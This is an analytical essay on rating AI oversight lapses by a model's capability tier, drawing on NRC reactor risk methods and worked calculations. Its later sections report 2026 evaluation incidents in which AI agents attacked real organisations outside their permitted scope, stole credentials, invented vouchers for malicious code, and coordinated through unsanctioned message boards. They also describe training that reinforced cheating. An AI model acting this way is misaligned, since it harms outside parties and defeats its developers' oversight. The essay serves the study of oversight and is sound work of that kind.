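# Rating AI oversight findings by the capability tier of the model concerned

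## Oversight findings, their significance and the missing risk number

Inspectors, auditors and regulators who check on AI developers often have to judge how serious a failure is before it has caused any known harm. Suppose a developer runs a misuse monitor, a program that scans what users send to a model and flags attempts to get help with crimes such as hacking or weapons work. An engineer turns the monitor off during a server migration and forgets to turn it back on for ten days. An inspector later finds the gap in the logs, but nobody knows of any harm from it. If the model is weak and can tell users little that they couldn't find in a library, the gap probably did no harm. If the model is among the most capable in the world, the gap may have let someone carry out an attack they couldn't have managed alone. The inspector has to rate how serious the failure was, even though the engineer's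 mistake is the same in both cases.

A *lapse* is a failure to do what a rule, a commitment or sound practice requires, such as leaving that monitor off. An *oversight finding* is an overseer's documented conclusion that a lapse occurred, whether or not harm followed. The finding's *significance* is its rated seriousness, which determines how strongly the overseer responds, from a note in the file to an order to stop. *Consequence severity* is how bad the harm would be if the lapse led to harm. It is one component of significance, along with the likelihood of the harm and how long the lapse lasted.

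A finding differs from an incident, which is actual harm or near-harm. If a system runs for ten days without a monitor and no misuse occurs, that is a finding but not an incident. An incident can also occur without a finding, since a skilled attacker can get past safeguards that were all switched on and working.

A finding also differs from a legal violation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspects American power reactors, distinguishes the two in *Issue Screening* (2026). Screening starts with a "performance deficiency", which is an operator's failure to meet a legal requirement or a standard it set for itself, when it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. A deficiency that is more than minor becomes a finding. A violation is a failure to comply with a legally binding requirement. An operator can therefore receive a finding for ignoring its own procedures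 even if it broke no law, and it can break a rule without having a performance deficiency. The NRC handles violations separately if they had actual consequences, were wilful or impeded the regulator. It assigns these their own severity levels and can impose fines. Including self-imposed standards matters for AI because many safety measures rest on policies that developers wrote themselves.

### How the NRC puts a number on a finding

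The NRC rates many reactor findings by *added risk*, the increase in expected harm that a lapse causes. Its main measure is core damage frequency, the estimated number of times per year that a reactor's fuel would overheat enough to be damaged. Every plant has a baseline frequency above zero, because equipment sometimes fails even when the operator does everything right. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), in effect since 18 May 2026, assigns a finding a colour based on the increase above that baseline. A parallel scale, with limits ten times lower, applies to large early releases, which are major escapes of radioactive material early in an accident.

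| Colour | Significance | Added core damage frequency, per year | Added large early release frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | very low | at most 1 in 1,000,000 | at most 1 in 10,000,000 |
| White | low | up to 1 in 100,000 | up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Yellow | moderate | up to 1 in 10,000 | up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Red | high | above 1 in 10,000 | above 1 in 100,000 |

Each boundary is ten times the one before it, so all estimates within a tenfold range get the same colour. The NRC chose such wide bands because it did not trust its estimates to be more precise than that, as it explained in its *Significance Determination Process Basis Document* (2006), which it has since replaced.

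The duration of the fault enters through a weighted average, which the NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) sets out. Staff take the core damage frequency with the fault present and weight it by the fraction of the year that the fault lasted. They weight the baseline frequency by the rest of the year, and add the two. Subtracting the baseline then leaves

added risk = *f* × (core damage frequency with the fault − baseline frequency),

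where *f* is the fraction of the year. A fault that doubles the danger for a week therefore counts for far less than one that doubles it for six months.

A case from South Carolina shows some of the work behind one of these numbers. On 2 November 2022, staff at the Virgil C. Summer plant were running a 24-hour test of an emergency diesel generator when a fuel pipe began to leak. They stopped the engine after about six hours and found a crack running 140 degrees around the pipe. Fuel lines on the plant's emergency generators had also cracked in 2003, 2014 and 2020, and each time the staff had replaced the part and carried on. The NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023) identifies the deficiency as the failure to find and correct the underlying weakness. The resulting "degraded condition" is the generator's inability to do its job. Inspectors separate the two because the rating applies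 to the operator's performance.

The NRC's analyst assumed that the crack grew only while the engine was running, and counted back through the engine's run history until the runs added up to 24 hours. This gave an exposure time of 162 days. The analyst then marked the generator as failed in the NRC's computer model of the plant and recalculated the accident sequences. About 96 percent of the added risk came from fires. In the leading sequences, a fire cuts the normal power supply, the second generator is unavailable, the operators fail to connect a backup line from a nearby hydroelectric site, and they then fail to control a turbine-driven cooling pump after the batteries run down. The model includes a probability for each event, such as 4.4 percent for the failure to connect the backup line. The added risk totaled 2.92 in 100,000 per year, a preliminary Yellow. At the same average rate per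 day, ten days of the fault would have added about 1.8 in a million, which is White, and five days would have been Green.

The analyst repeated the calculation four times with different assumptions. Doubling the chance that the operators would fail to connect the backup line roughly doubled the result. All four results were higher than the best estimate but still within Yellow.

The NRC had noted in its October report that the plant's owner, Dominion Energy, was still studying whether the engine could run long enough for portable emergency equipment to be brought into use. On 28 December 2023 the NRC still changed the rating, announcing a final rating of White (NRC, 2023). Dominion had shown that the generator could still run for six hours in an emergency, Newsday reported. (By 2023 the NRC had changed its labels, calling Yellow "substantial" and White "low-to-moderate".) So a rating can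 be disputed even when there is a mature risk model, but this dispute was about a specific question, how one engine would perform, which Dominion could investigate and the NRC could check.

### Why reactors have a number and frontier AI does not

The NRC can do this because it has a risk model for each plant that sets out accident sequences as chains of failures. The failure rates come mostly from the operating history of the whole industry, adjusted for the site. A plant exposed to hurricanes, for instance, may lose outside power more often than the average. Because the models are specific to the plant, the same diesel fault could be Yellow at one reactor and White at another that has more ways of getting power. If a second piece of equipment happened to be out for planned maintenance during the lapse, staff do not count the coincidence. They enter that equipment at its average availability,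 because the maintenance was unrelated to the operator's deficient performance.

The NRC calls these models approximations and wants staff to use them as "thinking frameworks" whose assumptions they can accept or challenge. It tolerates more uncertainty in a rating than in a licensing decision, reasoning that a rating concerns a past fault, usually one the operator has already corrected, and serves mainly to decide what the staff should do next. But it wants ratings to be repeatable, so that different people who start from the same inputs and assumptions arrive at the same result. This modest standard would be useful for AI ratings too, because it puts consistency before precision.

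An inspector who tried the same calculation for the ten days without a monitor would have some of the inputs. The exposure time is known, logs might give a rough count of suspicious requests, and tests could estimate the share of them that the monitor normally catches. The inspector would lack the other inputs, which are the chance that someone who slipped through went on to attempt an attack, the chance that the model's help made the difference between failure and success, and the size of the resulting harm. Reactor analysts can draw on decades of records of pumps, valves and power lines, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes caused with the help of an AI model. Developers also replace their models so quickly that experience with one may be a poor guide to the next.

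There is also no agreed end point. Reactor accidents of many kinds pass through core damage, so one frequency can cover them all. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, might contribute to a biological attack or the sabotage of a power grid, or cause damage by acting outside its developer's control. The accident sequences leading to these outcomes have little in common.

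Multiplying experts' guesses for every missing input would produce a number, but probably not a repeatable one. If two experts' answers differed by a factor of a thousand, one could rate a lapse Green and the other Red, and there would be no engine to test to see who was right. No model of this kind is yet generally accepted in the way that plant risk models are in reactor oversight.

The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* covers a separate procedure for findings whose significance is difficult to estimate with the quantitative tools. The NRC expects this difficulty to arise in exceptional situations, but inspectors of frontier AI developers ordinarily face it and still have to tell trivial lapses from grave ones.

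### The capability tier as a stand-in

The inspector often does have some evidence of how capable the model is. Several leading developers have published *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability in one domain at which the developer promises stronger safeguards, though the wording varies between firms. A biology threshold might be the point where a model could give real help in making a known biological weapon to someone with only basic scientific training. A model's *capability tier* is the band between two thresholds in which the developer or an evaluator places it. Each domain is rated separately, so a model may be in a high tier for cyberattack and a low one for biology. If the model with the missing monitor was far below the biology threshold, a would-be poisoner gained little from those ten days, but if it was above the threshold, he may have had access to the help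 that the developer had promised to guard against.

The tier could therefore serve as a *proxy*, an easily observed quantity that replaces one that cannot be measured directly. The proposal is that overseers should use the affected model's capability tier in place of the severity of consequences, and so rate the same lapse higher on a model near or above a dangerous-capability threshold than on one well below it. Reactor oversight also relies on a proxy, because core damage does not itself injure anyone. In 2006 the NRC described its two frequencies as "essentially surrogates for health effects". The substitution is better founded for reactors, because engineers can trace how core damage might lead to a release and then to illness, whereas the link between a model's tier and the harm a lapse could cause still needs an argument.

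## The argument for using the tier, with a worked calculation

If an inspector had every input, the added risk of a lapse in a misuse safeguard would be the product of four factors:

added risk = *N* × *r* × *c* × *H*

*N* is the number of attempts to get dangerous help from the model while the lapse lasts. *r* is the rise in the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards. A *safeguard* is any measure that keeps a model's dangerous abilities from causing harm, such as a monitor or a classifier that blocks harmful replies. Someone who gets past the safeguards gains an ability that the developer meant to withhold. *c* is the chance that this ability leads to severe harm, and *H* is the size of that harm.

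Logs and tests give the inspector some grip on *N* and *r*, and the tier stands in for *c* and *H*.

As in the NRC's calculation for a faulty generator, *N* grows with the fraction of the year the lapse lasted, and *r* is the difference between the faulty state and the normal one.

Published risk models for AI use similar factors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of people who would try a certain kind of attack by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of completing every necessary step, and the damage from a successful attack. Twenty people who each try five times a year would make 100 attempts.

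*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest published formula to this one. In it, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its safeguards keep misuse rare. The paper calculates yearly risk as attempts × damage per success × average chance of success, once with the AI assistant deployed and once without it, and the difference is the assistant's contribution. For a lapse, the inspector would compare that contribution with the safeguard off and with it on. The risk without any assistant is the same in both cases and cancels, which leaves the risk with the safeguard off minus the risk with it on.

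Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards as a source of delay. Suppose a novice needs 20 days with an unprotected model, and finding ways around the safeguards takes another 40. With safeguards, he needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success, if he doesn't give up first. The four-factor formula is cruder. In it, an attempt either gets past the safeguards or fails, and the added risk grows in proportion to the length of the lapse. The formula may therefore overstate the risk from short lapses when the attack itself is slow. In the delay model, only someone who works at an attack for more than two weeks counts as making an attempt, so a ten-day lapse could help with part of the work at most. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, though the parameters were only illustrative. Other kinds of harm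 could follow within days, and the four-factor formula fits those better.

### Ten days without a monitor, on three models

The numbers in this example are invented, and only the relations between them matter. Suppose people make 100 attempts a year to get dangerous help from a model, and its monitor is off for ten days. On average, they would make 100 × 10/365 = 2.74 attempts in that time. An attempt has a 0.02 chance of getting past the safeguards with the monitor on. With it off, the chance is 0.60 rather than 1, because the model itself still refuses some requests. The lapse therefore lets through 2.74 × (0.60 − 0.02), or about 1.6, attempts that would otherwise have failed.

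Suppose the same lapse occurs on three models in different tiers. A successful attempt leads to severe harm one time in a million on the weakest model, one in 10,000 on the middle model, and one in 1,000 on the strongest. If each severe event counts as one unit of harm, *H* is 1 for all three, and the added risk is the expected number of severe events the lapse causes.

| Model | Attempts in ten days | Rise in chance of getting past safeguards | Chance of severe harm after that | Added risk |
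|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low tier | 2.74 | 0.58 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.6 in 1,000,000 |
| Middle tier | 2.74 | 0.58 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 in 10,000 |
| Top tier | 2.74 | 0.58 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 in 1,000 |
| Top tier, further safeguards | 2.74 | 0.009 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 in 100,000 |

In the first three rows, the lapse is a thousand times worse on the top model than on the low one. That ratio doesn't depend on the number of attempts. With 5,000 attempts a year instead of 100, every figure would be fifty times higher. The core of the argument for the proposal is therefore that an inspector who has no idea how many attackers there are could still rank the same lapse on different models, as long as *N* and *r* are roughly equal across them.

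In the last row, the two models' safeguards are no longer equal. Each threshold calls for stronger safeguards, so the top model should have more than the middle one. Suppose it also has classifiers that screen every request and reply, and identity checks that make it hard for a banned user to open a new account. An attempt now succeeds with a chance of 0.001 when the monitor is on and 0.01 when it is off. Switching the monitor off raises the chance by only 0.009, and the added risk falls to about 2.5 in 100,000, less than a sixth of the middle model's. A rating by tier alone would wrongly treat the top model's lapse as the more serious of the two.

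With these numbers, the top model drops below the middle one if its *r* is less than 0.058, a tenth of the middle model's. This is plausible, since Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer aims to use safeguards to reduce a dangerous model's risk to that of an unprotected model at a lower capability level.

The result depends on trusting the remaining safeguards. If there is a one in ten chance that they don't work at all, so that the top model behaves as in the third row, the expected rise becomes 0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.58, or about 0.066. The added risk is then 1.8 in 10,000, slightly above the middle model's, so modest doubt about the other safeguards is enough to restore the order of the tiers. An inspector therefore has some reason to rely on the tier when nobody has tested those safeguards properly.

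The tier used to rate a lapse has to reflect what the model can do without safeguards, and the safeguards that kept working have to be counted in *r*. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo that followed a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, instead defines tiers by expected harm and allows safeguards to move a system into a lower one. That may suit a decision about release, but it would cause trouble in rating a lapse, because a low tier that depends on a monitor no longer describes the model once the monitor is off.

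### Four premises

Ranking lapses by tier gives the right order only if four things are true:

1. The harm to expect from the same lapse rises with the model's capability.
2. Developers' tiers track that rise.
3. The other factors do not fall enough, as capability rises, to cancel it.
4. The developer or evaluator assigns the tier accurately and honestly.

The worked example assumed the first two by giving each higher tier a larger *c*. But *c* depends on people as well as on the model. Someone who gets a good answer may lose interest or fail to obtain the materials, and a better model would change little in either case. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, and how well society has prepared, among the factors besides capability that affect risk. They also warn that developers who set capability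 thresholds without estimating risk may place them at different levels of risk in different domains. A top tier for cyberattack might then mean less danger than a top tier for biology, even if the tiers within each domain were in the right order.

The third premise failed in the last row of the table because *r* fell. *N* could also fall, for example if the developer gave only a few vetted customers access to its strongest model. But *N* could instead rise with capability, since a more useful tool may attract more attackers and let each try more often. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattack and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage. All four contributed to the rise in risk across the scenarios, and none was the main cause.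 If that is right, the tier carries some information about *N* too, and the gap between models is wider than *c* and *H* alone would make it. But the estimates come from human experts and from language models playing the part of experts, and the paper describes its results as illustrative.

The fourth premise matters because an error in the tier directly affects the rating. If a developer wrongly placed the top model from the third row in the middle tier, the inspector would understate the risk tenfold.

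### Why use the tier anyway

The best practical argument for using the tier is how much work it takes to rate findings without it. Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity specialists to estimate how AI would change the risk of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Of the 43 they approached, nine agreed to take part. Each was asked about ten risk factors at five levels of AI ability, so a full set was 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. They did this twice, with a workshop in between. Such a study takes weeks or months, and this one covered a single scenario. The researchers advised against using the exact numbers for decisions. An overseer can't commission a study like that for every finding that a monitor was left off.

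A tier, by contrast, usually exists before the inspector arrives. Capability thresholds are the most common way for developers to sort dangerous abilities into levels, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collected capability thresholds for cyberattack from seven developers. OpenAI had two, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if, among other things, it can automate a whole cyber operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. But Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without setting thresholds for it, so an inspector there would have had no published tier to use.

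Testing a model's abilities is also easier than estimating its risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that the knowledge needed to estimate risk is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about malicious groups. They call capability an "imperfect proxy for risk" but still recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, using risk estimates to help set them. The computing power used in training is even easier to measure, but they consider it a much poorer guide because it is further removed from harm.

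Their recommendation concerns whether a company should train or release a model. If a rating can tolerate more uncertainty than a licensing decision, as the NRC holds, a measure good enough to help decide on release should be good enough to help rate a finding. This inference isn't quite safe. A release rule only has to identify models that need more protection, and if it errs on the side of caution, the result is some delay. A rating scheme has to rank lapses, so the distance between tiers matters as well as where each threshold falls.

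A tier is also fixed before the lapse. A developer facing an unwelcome finding has every reason to argue that the danger was small, and it could argue over *c* and *H* for months, but it would have a harder time disowning a classification it had published itself. Ratings would be more repeatable, because two inspectors who looked up the same tier would start from the same point. They could also rate a lapse before it caused any harm, whereas a scheme that waited for evidence of consequences would rate the forgotten monitor as trivial until someone exploited the gap.

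Capability is not the same as risk. Murray and colleagues describe it as only the source of risk, and object that capability evaluations often miss how attackers behave, whom they target and how they do harm. An overseer who uses the tier accepts those omissions to get a rating that is available now. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how capable the model is, and the case for using the tier is strongest for weak models.

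### What the inability argument supports

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in the setting where people will use it. One kind, the *inability argument*, holds that a model is too weak to do serious harm even without any safeguards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a robber who won't steal a diamond because he is an infant. In a *control argument*, safety depends on restrictions that the developer imposes, as when the robber is in jail. A lapse in those restrictions matters only if the model is capable of serious harm, just as leaving the jail unlocked for ten days matters only if the robber can walk.

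*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes the same claim, giving as an example a system that cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". If that is true of a model, *c* is close to zero, and so is the product, whatever the values of *N* and *r*. Using the invented numbers, if the low-tier model had no safeguards for a full year, all 100 attempts would get through. The added risk would be at most 100 × 1 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is less than the middle model's risk from ten days without a monitor. An inspector could therefore give the lapse a low rating without knowing about the other safeguards.

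The same reasoning does not settle the rating for a strong model, because it gives only the maximum added risk. A low maximum is enough to justify a low rating, but the top model's would be about 2.7 in 1,000 if every attempt got through during the ten days. The true figure could be anywhere below that. In the table it was 1.6 in 1,000 with ordinary safeguards and 2.5 in 100,000 with better ones.

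The evidence behind inability arguments is lopsided in the same way, because a model's failure on a test is more informative than its success. Nobody can safely test whether a model will help carry out a real attack, so evaluators use harmless tasks that call for similar skills. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) advises developers to begin with the easiest ways in which a model could contribute to a cyberattack. A model that can't manage those probably can't manage the harder ones. Success on the tasks removes the reason for thinking the model harmless, but it doesn't show how often the model's help would end in a catastrophe or how large it would be.

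*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a sample safety case that breaks the claim of inability into capability "red lines" that the system has not crossed. A model below the first threshold in a domain is in roughly that position. Being just below the threshold is weaker evidence of inability than being far below it, because users may make a model more capable after release by retraining it or connecting it to better software. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask developers to show a margin of safety. They give GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The margin matters most when the lapse concerns the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could spend as long as they liked retraining a stolen copy.

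Once a model has crossed the first threshold, the inability argument no longer applies. The same researchers rate this argument as practical and potentially strong, but expect it to fail for very capable systems, which would probably have some of the dangerous abilities in question. Developers would then have to rely on control arguments, which depend on how well the safeguards work. In the worked example, the middle and top models differed tenfold in *c*, while the further safeguards changed *r* by a factor of 64, so an inspector who knew only the two tiers would miss the larger difference.

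## Whether the same lapse does more harm on a more capable model

The first premise is that the expected harm from the same lapse rises with the model's capability. A fair test would repeat one lapse on several models and measure the harm. In the summer of 2026, two AI developers and a government institute came close to running such a test by accident. They had set hacking exercises for AI agents, which are models with tools that let them act over many steps, and some of the agents attacked real people and companies.

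In the example of the forgotten monitor, a criminal wants to do harm and the model helps him. In the hacking exercises, nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone outside the exercise. The damage from such a lapse depends on the model's *capability*, which is what it can do, and on its *propensity*, which is what it tends to do without being told to. The factor *c*, the chance that getting past the safeguards leads to severe harm, then splits in two:

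*c* = *p* × *s*

Here *p* is the chance that the model attempts something harmful once the lapse gives it the opportunity, and *s* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. *p* depends on the model's propensity, and *s* depends mostly on its capability. A model that is twice as likely to succeed as another but half as likely to try is no more dangerous. Capability tiers measure only what a model can do, so they help estimate *s* but provide very little information about *p*. This limitation matters less for misuse, where the user supplies the intention.

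### Seven models in the same test

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The exercise used two simulated computer networks in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, explains that staff deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full ability. Nothing monitored the runs as they happened. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. An inspector could record this as a single lapse that applied to all seven models.

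In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or services on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had also run Mythos 5 more often.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

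The share of runs is a better measure than the number of actions, because a single agent took most of the 17 actions in one long campaign. By share of runs, Mythos 5 went out of bounds about seven times as often as Sol. If the runs were independent and both models were equally prone to going out of bounds, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty (by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts).

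The runs weren't independent, though, because one agent left public messages, accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that one of Sol's two actions involved an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Without that token, Sol might have had no unsanctioned runs, and some of the nine Mythos runs may have resulted from what an earlier one left behind.

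Capability probably doesn't explain the gap. Earlier models from the same two families performed almost equally well on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives a pass rate of 68.6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5. Unless their successors differ much more in capability, the sevenfold difference in behaviour suggests a difference in propensity. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but this is weak evidence because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model as prone to such actions as Mythos 5 would have about a 12 percent chance of taking none in nine runs.

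The software developer Simon Willison found the incident unsurprising, pointing out on his weblog that AISI gave the agents open internet access and removed the filters (Willison, 2026). Those conditions explain why the attacks were possible, but they were the same for every model and so don't explain why the models' records differed. The task could account for part of the difference. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules. If those runs fell unevenly across the models, the comparison is unfair. However, some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

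AISI found no harm from any of these actions. In the most serious case, a Mythos agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but the project's human maintainer refused. The results therefore show how often models attempted such actions, but almost nothing about how severe the consequences would be. AISI thought some attempts had come close to succeeding, because stopping them depended on people being alert. It also could not tell when the agent understood that its targets were real. An agent that thinks everything is a simulation believes it is still doing its exercise, so its conduct is a poor guide to what it would do if it knew the targets were real.

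### Two tiers in a simulated attack

AISI next compared two models in different tiers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at Critical, the higher of its two levels for cyberattack, so Sol was below that level. Other tests also show that Astra is better at hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that it got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that builds such tests for AI developers, reports that Astra beat Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels. Both models still failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those at the top level.

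Researchers at AISI ran the models in a full simulation with OpenAI's classifiers off and watched for supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that the real target relies on. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and its targets were outside the permitted scope. Astra completed one in 29.2 percent of runs and Sol in 6.3 percent, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026). This is the best evidence that the same lapse does more harm on a more capable model, because Astra, the higher-tier model, completed the attack 4.6 times as often in the same setting and no real person could get hurt.

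A completed attack requires both an attempt and success, so the two percentages are estimates of *p* × *s*. If both models tried in 30 percent of runs, Astra succeeded almost every time and Sol about one time in five, and capability would account for the whole difference. If every attempt by either model succeeded, the difference would come entirely from propensity. An overseer who only wants to know which lapse was worse can compare the percentages directly. But the capability tier would have predicted the result only to the extent that the difference came from *s*.

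Based on its own tests in realistic workplace settings, OpenAI describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or bypassing controls (*Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*). In one of these simulations, Astra had 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks and Sol had 73, although Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, according to a blog post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

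If Astra had also been about half as likely as Sol to try the attack in AISI's simulation, Sol would have had to try it in at least 63 percent of runs to fit the results. In the July incident, Sol left the permitted scope in only one of 35 runs. The two tasks were different, but it seems more likely that Astra tried at least as often as Sol in the simulation and that its better conduct at office work did not carry over. OpenAI warns in a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Since *p* can change between settings, an overseer could not fix the tier by adding a single propensity score.

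### Hacking exercises with the internet left on

In another group of cases, real organisations did suffer damage, and the order of the models was different. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that another company, Irregular, had supplied the exercises and that Anthropic's prompt told the models they had no internet access. A misunderstanding between the companies had left the connection open. OpenAI had a similar accident with an Irregular exercise, and says that Irregular has reported related incidents involving other developers.

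| Model | Tier at the time | Lapse | Actual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated; oldest of Anthropic's three | Internet left open in a test meant to be sealed | A company's credentials taken, and access gained to several hundred rows of its live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not stated; newer than Opus 4.7 | Same | Malicious software ran on 15 outside systems; credentials taken from a security company and used to go further into its systems |
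| Anthropic internal research model | Not stated; newest of the three | Same | One company's application broken into, after which the model stopped |
| OpenAI model, not named | Not stated | Same | One real website broken into; credentials found and used |

Anthropic considered the impact of Opus 4.7 the most serious. Opus 4.7 was the oldest of its three models and probably the weakest hacker among the released ones, since it passed 48.6 percent of AISI's expert-level tasks, twenty points below Mythos Preview. In all four of its runs, its written reasoning eventually identified the target as real, but it never stopped because of this. Mythos 5's reasoning included the point that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then returned to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real.

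Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warns that the incidents were not a controlled experiment. Each model had a different exercise. Opus 4.7's involved a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website, and without that coincidence its four runs might have caused no damage. The 141,006 runs are also not broken down by model, so the overall rate of six incidents, or about one in 23,500 runs, doesn't show whether Opus 4.7 went wrong more often than Mythos 5 or simply had more chances.

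The cases show why a stronger model need not do more damage. Basic, well-known techniques were enough to get past the organisations' defences, so *s* was probably already high for Opus 4.7, and a newer model's extra skill would have added little. If so, the difference in outcomes came from *p* and luck. A model's tier is more informative when the harm is difficult to cause.

The record of incidents also depends on which developers searched for them. Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. A developer that never searched its old test logs would have no incidents to report. Comparing disclosed incidents across developers could therefore penalise those that searched most thoroughly.

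### The Hugging Face breach

In OpenAI's case, the agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and had much harder obstacles to get past. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, between 11 and 13 July 2026 agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials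 and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

An inspector reading OpenAI's account would find several lapses. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, although the leaders of the response still did not understand the significance of the messages. OpenAI received the alert that led it to the breach on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the breach public.

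The breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI describes as comparable to Sol in scale. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 percent of the agents in the attack to the internal model and about 5 percent to Sol. Sol agents reproduced an attack that others had developed and copied some private data, but their attempts to get broader access failed.

This looks like strong evidence that propensity matters, since two models of similar scale were exposed to the same lapse and one of them did nearly all the damage. OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence and for collaboration with other agents, which would help explain the difference. But scale is only a rough guide to capability, and persistence can make a model more capable as well as more likely to misbehave. The 95 percent figure also can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many of the tens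 of thousands of agents OpenAI launched ran on each model. The internal model may have carried out most of the attack partly because most of the agents ran on it.

The lapses may also have raised the internal model's propensity. Some of its training took place while the agents had their unintended message board and a way to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced the cheating. A formula that treats *p* as a fixed property of the model would not account for this change. If a lapse during training changes what the model tends to do, its effects can outlast the fault, and neither the model's tier nor the number of days recorded in the finding would reflect them.

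A developer that tests one agent at a time could place a model in a tier that understates what hundreds of cooperating copies can do. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together passed milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the rest. An inspector rating this lapse would need to know how many agents were running, whether they could communicate, and how capable each one was.

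The task also had a large influence. ExploitGym has 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on impossible problems went looking for ways to cheat. The same lapse during a test with solvable problems might have had no consequences, whatever the model's tier.

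Outsiders have a limited view of this. OpenAI confined the METR and Redwood inquiry to a few days of July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agreed terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, which an inspector would need to know to estimate *r*, the rise in the chance of getting past them. The investigators could not run the internal model themselves, and OpenAI redacted some of the context on how it had trained and used that model. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to sort through the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

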